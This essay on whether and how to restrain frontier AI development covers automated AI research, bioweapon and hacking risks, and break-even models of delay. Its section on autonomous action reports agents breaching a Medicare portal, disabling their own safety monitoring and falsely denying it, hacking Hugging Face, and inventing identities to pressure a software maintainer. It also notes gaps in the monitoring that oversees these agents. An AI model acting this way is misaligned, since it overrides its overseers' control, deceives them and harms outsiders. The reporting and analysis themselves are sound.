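The acceleration seems likely to be real. The blogger thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, so the result is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. But a doubling of the pace could, for example, be an early stage of the loop running away, or most of the way to a ceiling at three times the old speed. One year of data from one company isn't enough to show which, and by the time there is enough, a runaway loop would be well under way. Supporters of restraint see this as a reason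 to act early, though someone who thinks the ceiling is close could see it as a reason to wait.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic either didn't notice or didn't report it, despite having better data than anyone else.

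### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic publishes its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which tracks who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

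Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is steep, and thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude comes close to fully automating the work by the end of 2027. But the index is a prototype, and Anthropic compiled it from internal records such as Slack messages. The share of tasks an AI leads is also a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. In the example with 4 months of fixed experiments, an AI could lead every task in the other 8 months and the company would still have to wait for the experiments.

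Staff surveys give even more dramatic results but deserve less trust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

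Automated research could also speed up safety work, which complicates the case for restraint. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute spent on research that AI itself carried out. A company that stopped using AI for research would therefore slow its safety work too. But at that ratio, automation mostly speeds up the AI development that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

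### Help with biological weapons

A pathogen that spreads from person to person scores badly on almost every criterion. It could kill millions, nobody can take it back once it is released, and vaccines take time.

AI could add to the danger in two ways. A general model could coach untrained people, so that more people could make a known pathogen. A specialised model like project B couldn't coach anybody, but it might help an expert design a pathogen worse than any that exists.

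The risk of a deliberate pandemic depends heavily on how many people are capable of starting one. If everyone with both the skill and the wish to start a pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, 10 such people in the world would create a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent, and 1,000 would create a risk of about 9.5 per cent. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how a model could create a large risk by giving more people the skill, without making any individual attacker especially dangerous.

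In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the decision and quotes Kaplan as saying that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu. Companies have since released far more capable models, so the concern has presumably grown.

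However, the finding was only that the model might help. Even if a model answers questions about laboratory work well, its user may not be able to do the work. Growing and handling a virus takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and an evaluator can't ethically run the experiment that would show whether the model helps. Anthropic sold the model with extra safeguards rather than withholding it, so it evidently thought that filters and monitoring could deal with most of the risk.

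That judgement depends on the company keeping control of the weights, because filters around a service don't stop an attacker who is running a private copy. Barnett and Scher expect that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors.

### Offensive hacking

A model that is good at hacking can find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. Many systems run the same software, so one flaw can expose thousands of them, and a model can work on many targets at once.

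Models can almost certainly carry out cyberattacks now. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg journalist Ghaffary mentions in passing that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company at first withheld from the public, was a further jump in capability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

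The best reason to leave hacking off the list is that defenders need the same skill. A software company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code before an attacker finds them, and once customers install a fix, that flaw is closed for good. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can quickly patch the human immune system. Most damage from hacking can also be repaired, at least if the victim keeps backups.

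Giving defenders a head start works well for a large company with a security team. But a small hospital may run old software that nobody maintains, and an attack on a power grid could kill people before anyone restored power. On balance, hacking looks like a better candidate for delay than for withholding, since defenders can repair a lot in a few months. It might deserve a stricter limit when combined with autonomy, because a model that can break into other people's computers can also escape its own restrictions.

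### Autonomous action outside human control

An agent can cause harm without a malicious user, who is the usual worry with pathogens and hacking. It might run into an obstacle while doing a task and take a step that nobody authorised, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than respecting limits. In more serious cases, the agent would hide what it had done or resist being stopped.

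By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the government learned of the breach only three months later, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

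Other companies' models have done similar things. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Even rare misbehaviour matters when AI agents act at large scale. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made in a month. Many of those blocks may have been false alarms, but Mint didn't report how many. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed only around 50 of them to a human.

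The monitors also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents up to late July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR hasn't confirmed this.

It is hard to say what the incidents reveal about the models. Anthropic told the US Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If misconfiguration is the main cause, the remedy is better engineering, and agents don't belong on a list of capabilities to withhold. But a misconfiguration that gives an agent access doesn't explain why the agent used it, and it explains even less why an agent denied what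 it had done.

Acting outside human control is more something a capable agent may do under the wrong conditions than a skill a developer can leave out of training, as it might leave out data on viruses. The developer can instead withhold those conditions, which are internet access, passwords, and long stretches of unsupervised work. This makes autonomy easier to limit than the other candidates while a model remains inside the company, but harder once customers can connect the model to whatever they like.

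### Disagreement over the list

The narrowest list contains only automated AI research. On this view, biology is a grave but ordinary misuse problem. Harm requires a malicious user, and a company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and keep the model's weights private. These measures don't help with automated research, because the company itself is the user and nobody involved intends harm. The argument is persuasive for models behind a well-guarded service, but much weaker once someone publishes or steals the weights.

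Forethought's own list is a little longer. Forethought would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating machine-learning research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

Some people would also count agents in general as too risky to build now. Aguirre's objection to systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence gives some support to this view, and the incidents of 2026 have strengthened it. But companies increasingly want frontier models for the long tasks that agents carry out, so a limit on all capable agents would affect more than a small part of AI. It would need a different justification from the one for targeted restraint.

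Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI, rather than a list of capabilities to withhold, until researchers have good grounds for confidence that work can resume without risking catastrophe. They think this could take decades. They expect AI to surpass people in every strategically important activity. Anyone who shares that expectation has little reason to single out four capabilities, particularly as the same training tends to produce them together.

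The opposite view is that the danger lies in how capabilities are used, not in the capabilities themselves. Knowledge of viruses helps vaccine makers as well as terrorists, and the law already punishes murder and computer break-ins whatever tool the criminal used. On this view, a skill shouldn't be withheld from everyone because a few would abuse it. This seems right for limited harms with an identifiable culprit, such as fraud. It works badly for a pandemic, where punishment comes too late to help anybody. It also doesn't clearly address automated research or an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the intended use may be innocent in both cases.

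The choice of list makes no difference to project A and a large one to B and C:

| Position | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only automated AI research | Build | Build, with safeguards against misuse | Hold back |
| Limit AI research and catastrophic technologies | Build | Hold back if it gives real help with pathogens | Hold back |
| Limit capable agents as well | Build | Hold back if it gives real help with pathogens | Hold back |
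| Halt all frontier AI | Build | Unclear, as it is large but not general | Stop |
| Punish harmful uses only | Build | Build | Build |

Supporters of every position except the last would restrain C in some way, mainly because the company wants to use it for AI research. People who otherwise agree are divided over B. Whether to restrain it depends on how much the model would help someone design a pathogen, beyond what that person could already do with published tools, and its developers could find this out.

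## How to weigh the risk avoided against the benefit lost

The question about project B concerns marginal risk, which is the harm a project adds compared with what would happen without it. If the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 5 per cent with the project and 4.8 per cent without it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

A dangerous capability can carry a small marginal risk. A model that could teach 1,000 people to make a pathogen adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model. The marginal risk can even be negative, for example if a careful company's product takes customers from a careless competitor.

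Companies have an obvious reason to like the argument that stopping alone would hardly change the total risk, but it can mislead. Suppose five companies are building similar models, and each correctly calculates that the argument holds in its own case. All five go ahead, and the total risk may be large. A government deciding for all five has to compare a world with these models to a world with none of them, so the marginal risk can be small in each developer's calculation and large in the government's.

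### A break-even rule

Waiting also costs lives if the delayed AI would have saved some. The simplest way to compare the two is to count only the lives of people now alive. A delay then pays if

*d*(1 − *r*) > (1 − *s*)*mT*

- *d* is the fall in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, if nobody undermines the delay.
- *r* is the chance that a rival cancels this gain by building the same thing anyway.
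- *s* is the share of the benefits that people keep through permitted applications.
- *m* is yearly mortality, the share of people who die in a year.
- *T* is the length of the delay in years.

The left side is the share of humanity that the delay saves on average, and the right side is the share that dies because of the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

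A one-year delay of an AI that would have ended all deaths is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, assuming the delay withholds all the benefits (*s* = 0) and there is no rival (*r* = 0). If people keep 60 per cent of the benefits, the threshold falls to 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30 points. A 50 per cent chance that a rival cancels the reduction in risk doubles that threshold to 0.60 points.

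| Benefits kept | No rival | 50% chance of a rival | 90% chance of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Each figure in the table is the smallest fall in risk, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay. This threshold is the same for a full stop that always works as for a narrow limit that keeps 90 per cent of the benefits but fails nine times out of ten.

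### What the rule assumes

The least realistic assumption is that the delayed AI would have ended all deaths as soon as it arrived. If it had prevented only a fifth of them, the threshold for a full stop when there is no rival would fall from 0.75 to 0.15 percentage points. So the right side of the rule is an upper bound on the lives lost by waiting.

The threshold is too high for two other reasons. The AI could have saved the people who die during the delay only if it had not caused a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent, this alone lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.60. And if a rival builds the same AI during the delay, people can get most of the benefits from the rival, but the rule still counts those benefits as lost.

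On the other hand, the rule counts only deaths. It leaves out illness, poverty and everything else AI might improve, as well as any harm the delay itself causes. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Research could move into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. An estimate of *d* has to allow for all this, and it could be negative.

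Nobody can measure *d*, but some people have estimated it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) put the chance that a superintelligence built that year would cause an existential catastrophe at 50 per cent. He guessed that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would lower this by about one percentage point. That would justify stopping completely if there were no rival, but not if there were a 50 per cent chance of one. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and an error of a factor of three either way would change many of the answers in the table.

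### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for short delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

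These cutoffs say little about a delay, because they assume that the only alternative is to go without superintelligence forever. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, *k* is 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. At 5 per cent risk, he would launch at once, and at 50 per cent he would wait 9.4 years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a short wait, since the work is soon done or waiting achieves little.

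The eight-month result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year, because a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die old, and only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population will die in the next year. Putting 0.75 per cent into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is probably years rather than months. The formula also gives a delay of about 11 years if the death rate stays at 2.5 per cent but superintelligence adds only 20 years of life.

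Changing his own assumptions also changes the answer. For the same 20 per cent risk, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a delay of 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If, in addition, extra years of life matter less the more of them a person has, the best delay is 1.1 years.

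Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after that point, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as the rate drops to 5 per cent. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

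The paper drew strong criticism. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls its acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Commenters on the online version objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of their own years leaves out both. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the standpoint as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. That seems fair, but a reader who remembers only the 97 per cent figure will draw a much bolder conclusion than the timing models support.

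### Growth against extinction

Economic growth is a weaker reason than longer life for accepting a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for every year of use. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This multiple rises as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the 10 per cent growth divided by the 1 per cent risk.

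How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57 per cent richer at a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

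Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept:

| What the AI brings | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth would barely change how much extinction risk is worth accepting, but halving the death rate would change it greatly. Longer life and extinction are both measured in years of life, gained or lost, so the value of longer life doesn't fade as people get richer. This suggests that the case against restraint should rest much more on medicine than on economic growth.

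Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these cutoffs compare using AI with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk has come down. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. At the same rate, a fall of 0.3 percentage points is worth about $30,000 per person. A delay that achieved this and cost each person $4,000 once would be well worth it, though one that lowered incomes permanently might not be.

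### When future people count

Extinction would prevent every future life, while a one-year delay prevents very few. Counting future people therefore adds a lot to the left side of the break-even rule and little to the right. If future people together matter nine times as much as everyone now alive, each percentage point of extinction risk counts ten times as much, and the threshold falls from 0.30 percentage points to 0.03. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts future people in a similar way, one generation at a time. For a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild, the same added danger counts twice, because it puts both lives at risk.

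If humanity's future is long enough, ordinary deaths during a short delay hardly affect the decision. It then depends on the risk that another disaster, which a safe superintelligence could have prevented, destroys humanity during the delay. McAleese puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.0001 per cent a year, far less than the one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk he expects from a year of alignment research. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are more serious dangers. By his reasoning, delay is a mistake if all these dangers and others add more than about one percentage point of extinction risk a year.

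People who care about the future can still accept more than a tiny risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Jones finds a more extreme result for an AI that brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But this is an argument against giving up AI forever, since later generations would still get their longer lives if AI arrived a year late.

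Some people also feel that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones's models and the break-even rule treat the two as equal. Anyone who feels this way should accept less risk than these calculations suggest, even if they care only about people alive today.

### Learning while going slowly

The break-even rule treats a delay as a single decision, but people can change their minds as they learn. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaw brings a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the overall risk is 2 per cent. If a year of testing would find the flaw half the time, and the developer would then fix it, the delay cuts the risk by one percentage point. The test would have been worth doing even if the project turned out to be safe.

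Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how fast an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. In their model, each sector can switch to a technology that grows faster but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. In their example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 per cent, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent.

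The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slower when growth is faster because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, so an irreversible mistake does more harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

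Companies adopt the technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms society can be very profitable, as disinformation can be for a social media platform. Taxing every use at the same rate would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can do better than no regulation by letting low-harm sectors use the technology freely while high-harm sectors wait until it looks safe enough.

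This is the closest that economic theory comes to an argument for targeted restraint, but the model is about using a technology, while much of the concern about AI is about building it. Automated AI research could count as a high-harm use, although it takes place inside AI companies. The model also assumes that people learn just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn less during a long wait.

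*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by doing, as a company scales up its technology, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is risky because the company can't undo what it has built, and waiting delays the benefits. The regulator knows less than the company, which is keener than society to go ahead.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. Of all the policies they consider, it gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows or wants. The company is always free to go slower than the cap, and if it does, it has probably seen a danger the regulator has missed. A required pace would make no use of this information. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator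 never has a reason to abandon later.

These results support slowing down in steps over either stopping completely or continuing without limits. They don't establish how fast the steps should be, which depends on how quickly people learn and how bad the harm could be. The model also includes only one company, so it doesn't account for rivals who could cancel the gain from slowing down.

### The argument from lost benefits

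Think tanks that favour light regulation, such as the R Street Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), generally oppose slowing AI because of what people would lose in medicine, energy and economic growth.

The potential medical benefits are the strongest argument against delay. If Amodei is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, a year's delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths. Old and sick people would suffer most, because they can't wait. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk, since extra income means more to them. Many supporters of restraint are young, healthy and well paid, and they should take seriously that delay could harm others more than it harms them.

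If delaying AI for a year did as much damage to health as losing a year of all ordinary science, a fall in extinction risk of about half a percentage point would make up for it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* estimates that life expectancy has been rising by 0.338 years every year and that science accounts for about 56 per cent of the rise, so a year of the world's science adds about 0.19 years to a life. That is a little under 0.5 per cent of the 40 years that an average person has left. AI may speed up medicine far beyond its usual pace, which would push the required fall in risk towards 0.75 percentage points.

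If clinical trials take ten years either way, a drug discovered a year later reaches patients a year later. The loss is smaller only if something else is holding the drug back, such as a shortage of places to run trials.

AI might also help engineers design better batteries and reactors, but if a power plant has to wait years for permits and a grid connection, getting the design slightly later may not delay the plant at all. Jones's results suggest that in rich countries, economic growth justifies only a small risk of extinction.

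Supporters of a targeted limit reply that it would free resources for other fields. Companies could move chips and engineers from building the next frontier model to drug discovery. If this worked perfectly, *s* could exceed 1, and a delay would be worthwhile for any reduction in risk.

It is too optimistic to assume that redirecting resources to specialized models would make up for the benefits lost by withholding general ones. Chips can switch from training a general model to training a biology model almost overnight, and many engineers could switch within months. Money is harder to redirect, because investors paid for those chips in the hope of profits from general models, and some of them would leave AI altogether. More computing power also does little for a field that is short of laboratory data. A general model may also turn out to be the best tool for medical research.

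A limit can also discourage work that it doesn't cover. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. A law aimed at AI research might discourage investors in biology models just as much.

A targeted limit leaves today's general models in place, and hospitals and laboratories are far from using everything these models can do. It is therefore plausible, though still a guess, that a one-year limit would keep 60 per cent of the benefits. That figure would be much less plausible for a ten-year limit, because the gap between the AI that is permitted and the AI that could be built would keep growing.

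### Projects B and C

The projects and the figures below are invented. Suppose that using project C for AI research would have a 10 per cent chance of setting off runaway progress, that runaway progress would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of preparation would remove 15 per cent of the danger. Then *d* is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points.

If the company postpones the whole project for a year, people might keep 60 per cent of the benefits. With a 50 per cent chance that a rival cancels the gain, the threshold is 0.60 points, so the delay isn't worthwhile. If the company sells the model but keeps it from AI researchers for a year, people might keep 90 per cent. The threshold is then 0.15 points, and the delay is worthwhile even if some customers get round the restriction and *d* falls to 0.2.

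Someone who puts the chance of runaway progress at 1 per cent would get a *d* of 0.03 and reject both delays. But both thresholds assume that C would lead straight to the end of all deaths. If C is only a somewhat better coding assistant, the benefits lost and the danger are both far smaller. As Jones points out, AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could transform living standards. Combining the highest estimate of C's benefits with the lowest estimate of its risk would therefore be inconsistent.

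The numbers are different for Project B because it wouldn't end all deaths, and a pathogen designed with its help probably wouldn't kill everyone. Suppose that B would eventually prevent 1 per cent of deaths, or about 620,000 a year, and that the danger is a pandemic that kills 1 per cent of humanity. Both sides of the rule shrink by a factor of 100. Assuming there is no rival, delaying B for a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such a pandemic by more than 0.75 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from delaying one model, particularly if published tools already offer some of the same help.

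If the company instead builds B but gives access only to vetted laboratories, people might keep 95 per cent of the benefits. The threshold then drops to 0.0375 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700. B could easily add that much risk if anyone could download it. But if someone else is about to publish a similar model, *r* is close to 1, and restricting access to B would achieve almost nothing.

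## What to keep building under a targeted limit

The break-even rule depends heavily on the share of AI's benefits that people keep under a limit, and that share depends on what developers may still build.

### Limit, permit, encourage

Besides limiting the most dangerous capabilities and permitting those that are generally good for society, Forethought would encourage capabilities that help governments, companies and the public cope with rapid AI progress:

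- Forecasting, so that decision-makers know which capabilities are coming.
- Policy analysis, to work out the possible responses and their likely effects.
- Negotiation, to find trades or treaties that leave both sides better off.
- Teaching, to bring officials and the public up to date quickly.
- Ethical deliberation, for example about whether digital minds could be sentient.

Forethought calls these "artificial wisdom" and hopes for systems that are as superhuman at them as chess programs are at chess. The comparison is too optimistic, because a chess program learns from millions of games that each end in a clear result, while a policy may take years to show its effects and people may still disagree about whether it worked. Forecasting is the most promising of the five because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. The others draw on knowledge of almost everything, so the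 best tool for them may be a future general model, which a limit would delay.

Governments could support these capabilities with grants or prizes, or by building the systems themselves. They could also use advance market commitments, promises to pay for access to an AI system once it reaches a stated level, perhaps on a benchmark. With a grant, the public bears the risk of failure, whereas governments pay out prizes and commitments only if the developer succeeds. If payment depends on a benchmark score, companies may tune their systems to the test. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds another option, steering computing power towards beneficial projects.

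Forethought expects a targeted limit to meet less resistance from industry than a ban on all large training runs. It would also give other countries less reason to race, because they would share in the permitted capabilities. Some of the encouraged tools, such as one that finds treaties both sides would sign, are even more useful if a rival has them too.

### A benefit that didn't need a frontier model

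A Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening is the best evidence that a valuable application can work without a frontier model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk mammograms went to a second radiologist.

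The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
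| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did so narrowly.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. The clearest benefit is less work for radiologists, whose screen reading fell by 44 per cent in interim results. The trial covered one country, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists, so hospitals elsewhere may see different results.

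The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Its developers trained and tested it on a little over 200,000 examinations. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in this way, and that a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. A complete halt to frontier training in 2021 would not have affected this project.

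Many products fall in between. The *Thomson technical report* describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, built a model for professional work in three months by retraining open-weight Qwen models. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial laboratory reports that the final training run cost less than $450,000 and that the model averaged 78.5 on the developers' tests, against 79.5 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It was clearly worse at coding. A company could keep making such products under a limit on frontier AI, but only because someone else had already trained and published a capable general model.

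### A benefit that did

The mathematics results of 2026 came from the companies' most advanced models. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The general model in LEAP outperformed the specialised provers by a wide margin, so a specialised system probably couldn't have replaced OpenAI's model.

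In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. A limit that delayed training these models by a year would have delayed most of those solutions by about as long. That would have been a real loss to mathematics, but the delay would have caused few deaths, and many of the problems had already been open for decades. A limit that only prevented the models from being used for AI research would have harmed mathematicians very little.

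### Bounded services

Some benefits seem to need broad ability, so several researchers have proposed broadly capable systems that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to prevent.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Instead of one general agent, there would be many services, each doing a defined task with limited time and resources. A translation service would translate the text it was given and have no goals concerning its future translations. For a larger job, people would combine services. One might suggest drug molecules and another predict which are toxic, and a chemist would decide which to make.

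Using a collection of services gives up much of an agent's convenience, because someone has to divide the work and check what passes between the services. It also restricts memory. Even a chatbot needs to keep track of the conversation, and the more a system remembers from one task to the next, the harder it is to be sure that its goals are short-term. There is no clear point at which a collection of services becomes an agent.

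Drexler also expected services to automate AI research, since developing new services is itself a service. His design would make AI easier to control but wouldn't necessarily slow progress, so a targeted limit would have to prohibit automated AI research. Individual services were widespread by 2026, including the Swedish screening software, but nobody had built the comprehensive version, and the leading companies were focusing on general agents.

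### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build AI that understands the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this a Scientist AI. A later paper from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop it, sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety. According to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, it would work as follows:

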